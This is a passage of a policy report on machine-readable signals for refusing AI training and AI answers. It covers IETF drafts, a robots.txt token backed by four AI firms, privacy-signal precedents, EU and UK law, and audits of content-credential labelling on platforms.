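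Search was a harder problem because the word no longer describes a separate technology. Search companies told the group that they both use and train AI models to produce results. If a site's refusal of AI training covered those models too, the site could drop out of search, which almost no publisher wants. The group therefore needed an exception for search that would not defeat the opt-out. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a concern that a search company could train general models on publishers' content and call it search. The drafters address this by requiring that a model trained under the exception serve only the search application, but publishers have no means of checking that it does.

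Participants also debated where an excerpt ends and a summary begins. The October 2025 proposal allowed only verbatim excerpts. Nate Hake, a small publisher, liked this condition because he could explain it to other creators, and it preserved the old exchange in which sites supply content and search engines send readers. But "verbatim" would exclude translated or spoken excerpts. In April, participants voted 75% to 25% to remove the word, and the September draft allows translation, transcription and text-to-speech. Others warned that a ban on anything "generative" in search might cover a tool that crops images.

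The group's disagreement over AI answers was more about interests than wording. Publishers wanted a preference covering these answers more than almost anything else. They argued in April that crawling to supply chatbots with material was replacing search visits, and that small sites were losing readers while their names appeared beside garbled answers. One example was a "Frankenstein recipe" that combined the work of several cooks. They also objected that companies offering both search and AI summaries could bundle the two, so that a site could not accept one and refuse the other.

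Open-web advocates feared giving publishers too much control. Meredith Jacob argued that control over how people use information after publication conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. The advocates' strongest objection was to "automated processing", a catch-all category. Publishers wanted it because they cannot tell what many crawlers are for and cannot list future uses in advance. Lila Bailey of the Internet Archive pointed out that it would cover screen readers, captioning and other aids for disabled people. The group dropped the category. Two other participants thought legislators, not a technical body, should weigh readers' interests against publishers'.

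Search firms wanted room to keep using AI inside their products, and Krishna Madhavan of Microsoft wrote an alternative draft with finer controls over how much of a page a service may display. AI developers' positions are harder to determine. Cooper reports that people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were active in the group, while OpenAI contributed very little.

Even the September wording leaves unclear what counts as providing a page. The "ai-use" category excludes pages that the user directly provides. Uploading a document to a chatbot clearly counts, but Keller and Thomson list as unresolved whether pasting in a web address does too. If it does, people could get round a site's preference by pasting its links. If it does not, a publisher could object to a reader asking for help with a page already open on the reader's screen. AI agents that browse on someone's behalf make the line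 even harder to draw.

### Two signals from outside the group

Companies had meanwhile begun to offer their own signals. Cloudflare runs a network that sits in front of its customers' websites and can block crawlers. In September 2025 it launched Content Signals, which also go in robots.txt, and the IETF's *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025) is a version submitted to the group the next month. Cloudflare's categories are search, AI training and "ai-input", which roughly matches ai-use, so its customers could express a preference about AI answers while the IETF was still arguing over that category. But a crawler written to read one format may not read the other.

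Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, posted the more consequential proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, as an individual draft on 30 October 2026. Anyone may submit an individual draft, and it has no formal standing in the IETF. According to Cooper, people submit over 1,000 a year. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support for Kelley's draft the same day he posted it, and he told the group's mailing list that Anthropic had already started implementing it.

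Kelley adds no new kind of line to robots.txt. He puts a purpose, which he calls a policy token, where a crawler's name would normally go:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This refuses AI training on the whole site but allows it on the press kit, because the rule with the longer matching path takes precedence as usual. Google's existing software discards robots.txt lines that it does not recognise, as Sasson (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, so it would discard a Content-Usage line. The approach is practical because the software can already read a User-Agent group with an unfamiliar name.

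Under Kelley's scheme, a wildcard group never matches the token. An owner whose site already has `User-Agent: *` and `Disallow: /` has asked every crawler to stay out, but must add the new group to state a training preference.

The companies start at different times and do not all give the line the same effect, as Rijo (2026) sets out in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*:

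| Company | Start | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Adds a preference for grounding; retires its older opt-out tags on 1 March 2027 |
| Google | Early 2027 | Also keeps the site out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Keeps its existing crawler controls |
| Anthropic | Work under way, no date | None announced |

Grounding means retrieving pages when answering, so Microsoft's extra preference covers part of what the group calls AI use. Microsoft warns that sites that refuse grounding may become less visible in its AI products. A site owner who objects only to training cannot use Google's version of the token without also leaving Gemini's web-based answers, although the definition Kelley borrowed from the working group covers training alone. Neither company will change a site's ranking in ordinary search results because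 of the token.

### Relief for sites, or a rule written by those it restrains

The token is clearly more convenient for site owners because one robots.txt group replaces a growing list of crawler names, which Cooper calls its key value. It also has commitments from important companies, which the working group's drafts never had.

Cooper's reservations are about what Kelley's draft leaves out. It has no token for search, although the working group has largely agreed on a definition of search, and Google and Microsoft, which together run almost the entire web search market, could have supported one. Sites could then have allowed search and refused training in the same simple format. The draft also lacks a token for AI answers, although the industry's attention, Cooper observes, has moved from training to these uses. She thinks the IETF's verdict may not matter much, because the proposed group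 becomes the de facto standard if enough sites add it to their files, whether or not the working group adopts it.

Some publishers also object to the procedure. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' standards coalition, who called backing a draft before the IETF had reviewed it "the antithesis" of the standards process. This is the weaker complaint, because internet engineers often deploy a proposal before standardising it. Robots.txt was in use for 28 years before it became an RFC.

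Springer's other objection, that training stays permitted unless a publisher opts out, matters more because that default applies to every site whose owner has never heard of the token. The IETF group avoided choosing a default by taking no position on what "unknown" should mean.

The token also has limits that better wording would not fix. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for independent publishers, called it "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to stop buying material from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. He still thought it worth having as one more tool. Meta has not committed to the signal. Another gap is content that the companies have already collected. Bilder (2026) mocks this gap in *Bandits Hail Own Historic Pledge To Respect 'Keep Out' Signs On Barns*, in which the bandits agree to respect the signs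 after stealing the horses.

The four companies took the part of the norm that was closest to agreement and left out the parts that had blocked it, so the outcome was not simply a failure for the IETF and a success for the companies. The working group had put training, search and AI use into one document, which meant that a dispute over AI answers could hold up a training signal that most people could have accepted. The IETF's procedure probably did cause much of the delay to that signal.

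However, the same bundling gave publishers some leverage, because anyone who wanted an agreed training signal also had to take part in the argument about AI answers. The four companies now have less reason to do so, and publishers have less to trade. But publishers probably could not have won a strong preference covering AI answers at the IETF anyway, since the companies could have declined to implement it. A rule that the companies oppose needs a venue with power over them, and some governments have begun to provide one through copyright and competition law.

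### Whether crawlers comply

The new signals make breaches harder to detect because server logs record fetching, not training. Under the older method, a visit from GPTBot to a site that had blocked it was a visible breach. Under the policy token or `train-ai=n`, a company may still fetch the page for search, so a visit alone doesn't show a breach. A site owner could plant distinctive invented text and check whether a model repeats it, but a model can be trained on a page without reproducing it. Sites that want to detect breaches therefore have a reason to keep their old crawler-by-crawler rules alongside the new signal.

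ScalePost, a firm that tracks AI crawlers, found that the four companies' crawlers made about 1 billion requests over 30 days to more than 50 publisher properties, and that only 0.15% of the requests were for robots.txt. That share alone is not evidence of disobedience. RFC 9309 advises crawlers not to rely on a copy of the file for more than 24 hours, so a compliant crawler needs to fetch it only about once a day, however many pages it reads. The 0.15% amounts to about 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to about 1,000 per property per day, though an average can hide a crawler that never checks the file. ScalePost's figure also does not show whether the crawlers followed the rules they fetched.

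### The San Francisco meeting and after

Kelley's draft reached the group two weeks before the IETF met in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026. Hake, Cooper and others replied on the mailing list in the first days of November, and one participant asked how "no preference" differs from a preference in favour. The difference matters because the token treats an Allow line as an invitation to train but attaches no meaning to silence. On 6 November, Nottingham polled the IETF list about another interim meeting in February 2027, the month in which Microsoft plans to start honouring the token.

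On 25 November, five days after the San Francisco meeting ended, he started a new thread, *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns* (2026). Competition law is awkward for any body in which rivals write rules together. It is more awkward here because several of the largest buyers and users of web content sit in the same group as the publishers who supply it, and four of them had just backed the same terms on the same day.

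## When the law backs a preference signal

Publishers at the IETF wanted a preference signal that AI companies would have to respect, but the IETF could offer only a voluntary one. Web users had already faced a similar problem with advertisers. Over about a decade, they got two privacy signals that worked in almost the same way, but the law backed only the later one.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

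Advertising companies put code on many websites at once, so they can follow one person from site to site. In 2009 privacy researchers proposed letting people refuse this through their browsers, which would add a short line, `DNT: 1`, to every request for a page. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, endorsed the idea, known as Do Not Track, in December 2010. Firefox added the setting in 2011 and the other big browsers followed. In September 2011 the W3C set up a working group to standardise it.

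The group easily agreed on the line itself but fought over what a company had to stop doing when it received it. Advertisers wanted to keep collecting data to limit how often a person saw an ad, detect fraud and bill their clients, and privacy advocates thought these exceptions would let most tracking continue. In 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. The advertising industry had promised that February to respect a choice made by users, and it argued that a default setting is not a choice. Yahoo said it would ignore the signal from that browser. The industry's main coalition left the group in September 2013, and the W3C closed the group in January 2019 because few companies had adopted the signal and there was no sign that others planned to.

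California's 2013 Do Not Track law only requires websites to disclose how they respond to the signal, so a site can comply by stating that it does not respond.

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is just as simple. The browser sends `Sec-GPC: 1`. A group of researchers, browser makers and publishers launched it in October 2020, designing it for a legal duty that already existed in California. The California Consumer Privacy Act had given residents the right to tell businesses to stop selling their personal information, and rules that the state's attorney general issued in August 2020 required businesses to accept a browser setting as a valid way of using that right.

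The first public penalty under the act came in August 2022, against the cosmetics chain Sephora. Sephora let outside companies put trackers on its website in return for analytics and advertising services, and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, treated this as selling data. His complaint alleged that those companies still received customers' data when GPC was switched on. Sephora did not fix the problem within the 30 days the law then allowed. It settled for $1.2 million without admitting liability, and agreed to honour the signal and report to Bonta's office on its progress. In September 2025 the retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million to California's privacy agency over failings that included ignoring the signal.

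In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires browser makers, from 1 January 2027, to offer a setting that sends an opt-out signal. He had vetoed a broader version a year earlier. The law matters because Chrome, Safari and Edge had no such setting when it passed, so most people had to install an extension to use GPC.

Compliance is much better than it was for Do Not Track, but patchy. Consumer Reports, a US consumer group, tested 40 online retailers in 2025 and found that 12 appeared to ignore the signal. The sample is small, and outside testers can see a retailer's ads and trackers but not the contracts behind them.

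These two cases differ in more than legal backing, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the law. The W3C group had to define tracking from scratch, with companies that tracked users among its members, while GPC could use the statute's definition of a sale and did not need the advertisers' agreement. Fewer people sent GPC, so honouring it cost companies less. By 2020 European privacy law had also led many sites to install consent software that could process an opt-out.

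Still, the law is probably the main reason for the difference. Some companies honour GPC only for visitors from states that require it, even though the signal, the company and the software are the same for visitors from other states. Default settings are further evidence. Brave and DuckDuckGo's browser send GPC by default, which advertisers had refused to accept from Microsoft, but businesses in California have to honour it anyway.

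Investigators can check compliance with GPC by watching trackers load in their own browser, but they have no similar way to check compliance with an AI training signal because they cannot watch a training run.

### The EU's opt-out from text and data mining

European copyright law normally requires permission to copy a work, and collecting web pages for training involves copying them. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which the directive defines as automated analysis of text and data to generate information. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose, unless the owner has expressly reserved the work in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for content on the web (Article 4(3)). A company that mines a reserved work without a licence infringes copyright, unless another exception applies.

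A preference signal that meets this test has legal force in the EU, no matter who designed it. The directive does not list which signals qualify.

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, summarised in the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, requires anyone placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations made under Article 4(3). The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce this since August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Copyright is territorial, so an author may struggle to sue in Europe over a model trained in the United States. The AI Act's preamble tries to get round this by stating that developers should meet the obligation wherever the copying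 took place, as W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol* notes.

The AI Act also helps a little with detection by requiring developers to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's template for the summary requires them to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Such a list would probably include a national newspaper but not a food blog, although the Commission recommends that developers voluntarily answer questions about particular domains.

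The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they meet these duties, is more specific about signals. Under Measure 1.3, signatories commit to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, and any later version of it that the IETF shows to be workable for both AI companies and publishers. They also commit to follow other suitable machine-readable protocols that an international or European standards organisation has adopted or an EU-level process has identified. Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but Article 53 still applies to both.

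Robots.txt is the only signal Measure 1.3 covers by name. The IETF has not finished a successor, so the Commission's own process matters more than its drafters may have expected.

### The missing list of protocols

The Commission opened a consultation in December 2025 on which opt-out protocols should count, and extended the deadline to 23 January 2026. It started from a study of the technical options by the EU's intellectual property office. According to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*, workshops would follow to reach general agreement on a list, which the Commission would review at least every two years. Code signatories and other developers covered by the AI Act would be expected to respect every protocol on the list.

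One candidate is the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which a W3C community group designed around Article 4(3). A publisher can put `tdm-reservation: 1` in a file on its server, in the header sent with each page or in the page itself, and can add a link to its licensing terms. But anyone can start a W3C community group, and the reports of such groups are not W3C standards. TDMRep therefore does not obviously qualify as a protocol adopted by a standards organisation, and its best way into the code is the Commission's list. It also reserves all mining, so a publisher cannot use it to refuse AI training while allowing other kinds of analysis.

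Another candidate is the data mining field in the photo metadata standard from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The field stores the refusal inside the image file, which would help photographers whose pictures appear on other people's websites, although software often strips metadata out of images. For these creators, the Commission has also been studying a central registry that would identify works by digital fingerprints taken from their content, so the works would need no label.

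New formats keep appearing. In December 2025 a group of mostly American publishers and network companies released Really Simple Licensing, in which a site's robots.txt points crawlers to a file of terms that can include a price. Paul Keller, who co-edits the IETF vocabulary, complains in the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2* that each of these systems has its own vocabulary. A crawler's operator has to know whether one format's "ai-input" covers the same uses as another's "ai-all", and no court can decide that in advance. Keller fears that without an open standard, opt-outs will become the basis for a new layer of middlemen who charge for access to the open web.

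*AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*, a summary by the picture agencies' association CEPIC, reports that the consultation evaluated seven protocols and found strong disagreement. In its reply to a March 2026 Parliament resolution, the Commission said the process was still under way, and it appears not to have published a list by early December 2026.

The arrangement is somewhat circular because the IETF drafts leave the legal effect of a preference to the law, while EU law leaves its format to standards bodies and a list that does not exist yet. The token that four AI companies backed in October uses robots.txt syntax, but it is unclear whether Measure 1.3 covers it, because it doesn't name a crawler and no standards body has adopted it.

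### What the courts have settled

The leading case on machine-readable reservations comes from Hamburg. LAION, a German non-profit, published a dataset of almost six billion links to captioned images. Developers used the dataset to train image generators. While building it, LAION downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website to check that the caption matched. Kneschke sued. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated access.

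The regional court ruled for LAION in September 2024. It relied on a separate exception for scientific research, which has no opt-out, so it did not need to decide whether the agency's terms were a valid reservation. It suggested in passing that they might be, since modern AI can read plain language.

The appeal court upheld the result in December 2025 but was stricter about the terms. It held that a machine must be able to act on a reservation in practice. LAION had argued that software must be able to find, understand and correctly classify a restriction without risk of misreading it. The judges had to assess the technology available in 2021, when LAION copied the picture, so the ruling leaves open whether the same terms would work against a crawler that can read them today. For now, a publisher that relies on its terms and conditions alone is taking a risk.

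Many people expected the EU's highest court to go further in case C-250/25. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and a Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025. Two concerned whether training on press articles needs permission or falls under the mining exception. The other two concerned whether a chatbot's answers can infringe the separate right that EU law gives to press publishers.

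In an opinion delivered on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges to reject the training questions as hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He does not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers, and he added that the mining exception generally permits training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he describes some of his views on the hypothetical questions as provisional.

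He was tougher on chatbot answers. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reported the opinion as a defeat for Google, which is fair for this half of it. In his view, whether a chatbot that retrieves an article infringes the publisher's reproduction right depends on two things:

- How it got the article. Access is unlawful if, for example, the chatbot bypassed an effective technical barrier such as a paywall.
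- What the answer contains. Publishers have no monopoly on facts, but an answer may infringe if it reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

He would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible measures to prevent them.

Neither test gives much weight to a preference signal. A line in robots.txt only states a wish and, unlike a paywall, doesn't keep a crawler out, so it may not count as an effective barrier. If the judges follow Szpunar's opinion, publishers could win something on AI answers, the issue that had blocked the IETF group, without anyone deciding what counts as a valid training opt-out. The Commission had told Parliament that this case would bring a ruling on the mining exception. The judges are not bound by the opinion, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit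 on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation.

The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel has a different objection. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), he counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, and he points out that no competition authority has found this to be true. The British authority had just acted on the opposite view.

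### The UK order against Google

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 if it finds that the company's power over some digital market is large and likely to last, and that its position there is strategically important. It does not have to prove wrongdoing. It can then impose conduct requirements, which are rules written for that one company, after consulting the public and showing that the rules are proportionate. The CMA can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

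The CMA gave Google this status in general search on 10 October 2025. The worry about AI was that publishers had to let Google's search crawler in to appear in search results, and Google then used the same pages for AI Overviews, the generated answers it places above the links. The CMA proposed a rule in January 2026 and issued the final version on 3 June. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) has these main terms:

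- Publishers can withhold their content from the training and grounding of Google's generative AI, both in search and in products such as Gemini. Inside search they can do this for a single page or directory.
- Google may not lower a site's ranking, or display it differently in ordinary results, because it opted out. It also may not retaliate against the site in other countries.
- Google may not get round an opt-out by, for example, paying somebody else to crawl the site.
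- Google must attribute content clearly in AI answers and tell publishers how often users see and click on it.

Google had opposed several of these points. It argued that page-level controls would need constant re-crawling, but the CMA said it had seen no evidence of this. Publishers warned that if they withheld their articles only from grounding, Google could still use them to fine-tune its search models. The CMA agreed and added fine-tuning to the final text, although Google does not have to remove anything its models have already learned.

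Many publishers also wanted separate controls for training and grounding outside search. Google objected that a site could then free-ride by accepting grounding, which brings traffic, while refusing the training that makes the products possible. The CMA saw no evidence that it needed to split the control, so Google can let one token govern both Gemini training and Gemini's web-based answers without breaking the UK order.

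The CMA also allowed Google to keep using open datasets, which are available to everyone. So the order closes the gap that critics found in the four-company token for buying from outside scrapers, but not the one for public archives.

Most of the order took effect six months after publication, at the start of December 2026, and Google has until March 2027 to provide the page-level controls. Google must report on its compliance every six months in the first year. A second CMA order, on fair ranking, requires Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features.

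Google moved faster than it had to. InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026) reported that it began testing an opt-out switch for UK site owners on the day of the order. Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google intends to offer the switch worldwide. The order covers only what Google shows to users in the UK, so publishers elsewhere depend on Google following through.

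It is unclear how many publishers will use the switch. A site that opts out keeps its ranking but gets no visitors from the AI features, which take up more of the results page each year. Several publishers told the CMA that they would feel unable to opt out, and that they also needed fair payment terms. In January, the CMA said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) that it would wait 12 months to see how its first measures worked before deciding on payment. In June it said that it might bring this work forward.

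### How long each route took, and whom it binds

| Route | Time taken | Position in December 2026 | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track at the W3C | Over 7 years | Closed without a standard | Nobody |
| Global Privacy Control | 22 months from launch to the Sephora settlement | Enforceable in California and several other states | Businesses covered by those states' privacy laws |
| EU opt-out from mining | Over 7 years since the directive | Binding, but with no agreed list of formats | Anyone mining works in the EU; developers selling general-purpose models there |
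| UK order | 17 months from opening the Google investigation | Mostly in force | Google, for users in the UK |

The two short times understate how long the process took, because legislators had done much of the work beforehand. California passed its privacy act in 2018, and the UK passed its digital markets act in 2024. Even so, the CMA opened its investigation into Google in January 2025, the same month the IETF approved its working group, and had a binding rule by June 2026.

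The CMA moved quickly partly because it was dealing with one company. An order to Google does not need a shared format, so the CMA could let Google design its own switch and then check whether it worked. The EU's duty applies to every developer of a general-purpose model, so somebody has to decide which signals all of them must read. That decision raises the same argument over vocabulary that held up the IETF. Google warned the CMA that the industry might settle on a different standard, and the CMA committed to considering a change to the requirement if one emerges.

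The drawback of the UK's approach is that publishers get a control that works only on Google. A publisher that wants the same from OpenAI has to rely on copyright law or OpenAI's goodwill, unless the CMA first finds that OpenAI also has strategic market status. Google complained that the order could leave it under heavier restrictions than its closest AI rivals. That complaint is reasonable, though none of those rivals runs a search engine that publishers cannot do without.

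## Industry-run formats: schema.org, content labels and agent protocols

Publishers need Google's search engine, which gives Google a lot of power over how they describe their own pages. The vocabulary they usually use to do this, schema.org, came from search companies rather than a standards body.

### How schema.org gets a new tag

One of schema.org's founders explained in a 2014 email thread that site owners had several vocabularies to choose from before 2011, and that many were too confused to use any. The thread survives in a reply from Peter Mika of Yahoo. The search companies agreed on the small set of terms they cared about, and repeatedly had to pull back from specialised subjects that didn't matter to them.

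For years a steering group oversaw schema.org. R.V. Guha, who headed the group, and Dan Brickley, who ran the project day to day, both worked at Google, according to *About Schema.org*. Since 2026 Google has run schema.org directly, as it does the Chromium browser project. *Relationship between CG and Schema.org*, a notice on the W3C's website, says Google has ultimate control because it owns the domain name. The W3C hosts a discussion group for the project but has no authority over the vocabulary.

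Anyone can propose a tag on schema.org's public GitHub page. If the maintainers like it, they add it to the "pending" area in a regular release. *Extend Schema.org* (2023) explains that they later move the tag into the core vocabulary or drop it, depending largely on whether people use it. They also discourage proposals for tags that no application plans to read. The W3C warned participants early on that schema.org would sometimes move faster, and with less open discussion, than a standards group.

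Sites add the tags because search engines reward them. A recipe page that tags its cooking time and readers' ratings may appear in Google with a photo and a row of stars, which attracts clicks. In another 2014 email chaals, who worked at the Russian search company Yandex, wrote that schema.org would never have spread as it did if search engines had not planned to use it. Search engines can also withdraw the reward. In August 2023 Google stopped showing the drop-down questions and answers that one tag produced, except for well-known government and health sites. The tag remained valid but lost its main use for most sites.

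A site can mark an image as AI-generated by putting this in the page:

```
<script type="application/ld+json">
{
  "@context": "https://schema.org",
  "@type": "ImageObject",
  "contentUrl": "https://example.com/flood.jpg",
  "digitalSourceType":
    "https://schema.org/TrainedAlgorithmicMediaDigitalSource"
}
</script>
```

The long value at the end means that a trained model made the image. If the site owner replaces it with `DigitalCaptureDigitalSource`, the tag labels the image as a photograph taken with a digital camera. Software can check that both versions follow the format, but it can't tell from the tag which one is true.

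Google punishes some false tags by refusing to show the stars and photos for sites it catches. That deters a restaurant from inventing ratings, because it wants the stars. But someone who publishes a fake news story about a flood doesn't need the tag and can leave it out.

### Content Credentials, from camera to screen

Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other companies founded C2PA in 2021 to make such statements harder to fake. Its format, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record called a manifest to an image, video or sound file. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes the purpose as telling apart what a sensor captured and what a model synthesised, and identifying how far AI tools have altered a human's work. A news photograph would go through these steps:

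1. The camera computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It puts the hash in a manifest with statements about the device, the time and how the image came about. It then signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
2. An editor crops the picture. The editing software adds a second manifest that lists the change, keeps the first one inside the file, and signs with its own key.
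3. The newspaper publishes the file with both manifests.
4. A reader's software, called a validator, recomputes the hash, checks the signatures, and looks for the certificates on a list of trusted signers. It then shows the history, usually behind a small "CR" icon.

An AI image generator begins the same chain with a manifest that records a model as the source.

The signature proves who made a statement but not that the statement is true. A photographer could point a signing camera at a screen with an AI image on it and get a correctly signed "capture". *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes a cruder trick, pasting the icon onto a picture that has no credentials.

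Signing has weaknesses too. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested the specifications and several validators in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. The photographer Adam Horshack had got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. One of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid months later, another validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns.

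The researchers also changed the location recorded in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator didn't detect the change because the camera's signature doesn't cover that part of the file. A file from an Arizona election-office trial passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had altered it. C2PA certifies products largely on the makers' own reports and doesn't examine their code.

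Krawetz has criticised C2PA for years, and some of the goals the team tested go beyond what the coalition promises. The coalition claims only that validators can detect tampering with the credentials and the protected parts of the file, but the Nikon forgery shows that even this can fail. Google and C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions, but the April 2026 version of the specification addressed none of the remaining ones.

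Most people who want to hide an image's origin don't need any of these attacks. A screenshot removes the manifest, and so do most upload systems, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Viewers can't infer anything from a missing manifest, because most genuine pictures don't have one either.

### What platforms do with the labels

Several groups have tested the last step by uploading AI content whose origin they knew.

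| Test | Uploads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 labelled, or 33% |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | One platform disclosed it; all eight removed the credentials |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
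| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Output of ten popular AI tools on four platforms | 61% labelled |

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post posted a video from OpenAI's Sora after confirming that it had valid credentials. Only YouTube added a disclosure, and users had to open the video's description to find it. Google (YouTube), Meta (Facebook and Instagram) and Microsoft (LinkedIn) all sit on C2PA's steering committee.

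Some labelling failures begin with the company whose AI tool made the content. The first audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label images from their own AI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Indicator's second audit, reported that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to what its AI app produced. Results could be much better when the company behind the tool marked its content. IPTC notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models in the second audit.

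*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), the most recent audit, gives a better idea of what people see. It tested uploads on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and had experts examine 500 public posts on subjects such as elections and health. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that the experts found, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The platforms labelled 61% of the test uploads because the researchers had chosen content that carried standard signals, but people who want to deceive can use a tool that adds none.

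These percentages can't be read as a clean trend because each team used different tools and platforms. But when Indicator repeated its own test after five months, every platform except Instagram had improved. Platforms can evidently label known AI content, so the companies' priorities explain more of the gap than the technology does. They have a reason to hesitate, since some studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that people engage less with posts labelled as AI.

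### What the EU, China and California add

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a form that machines can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Parliament and the member states agreed on that deadline instead of the Commission's proposal of February 2027, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported in May. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that companies now risk fines if they fail to mark content. The maximum for a large company is 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for breaches of the act's copyright duty. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) also allows the Commission's AI Office to inspect premises and impose fines for the systems it supervises directly.

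A code of practice fills in the method. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, start from the premise that no single technique is good enough yet. Signatories therefore have to put two marks on images, video and audio:

- signed metadata that records whether AI made or altered the file
- an invisible watermark, meaning a pattern hidden in the content itself, which can survive when somebody strips the metadata

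Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither. Signatories must also offer a free detector. Different companies' detectors must work together by 2 February 2027, so that fact-checkers don't have to try each one. In August 2026 Indicator could find detectors for only six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of them.

The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) concludes that no other technology meets the code's criteria for signed metadata. The watermark may also become an industry format. OpenAI now adds Google's SynthID watermark to images because metadata is easily lost, and Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, lists Apple, NVIDIA and ElevenLabs as partners too. An EU duty is thus helping to spread formats that American companies designed. Work on EU-wide technical standards for marking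 continues, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to prove to national authorities that its own method is adequate. As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. Neither xAI nor the image generator Midjourney was on the list.

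The code is weakest when content is uploaded to platforms. Signatories that run online platforms are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata, which the code defines as purely voluntary. So although Google and Meta must mark what their AI tools generate, they can sign the code and still remove the marks on YouTube and Instagram. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce risks to society and lists labelling deepfakes as one way to do so, but it does not make labels compulsory.

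China covers the upload as well. Its labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, on the same day as a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, which sets out the form of the labels and the metadata. Companies whose services generate content must add a visible label in most cases where it could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms have to check uploads and sort them:

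- If the metadata shows that AI made the content, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
- If there is no such metadata but the uploader declares it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
- If there is neither but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected.

The rules also forbid maliciously deleting or forging labels. Users can ask for a file without the visible label, but they must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the company must keep a record for at least six months. Chinese authorities could set one format for everybody because they did not need the companies that would use it to agree.

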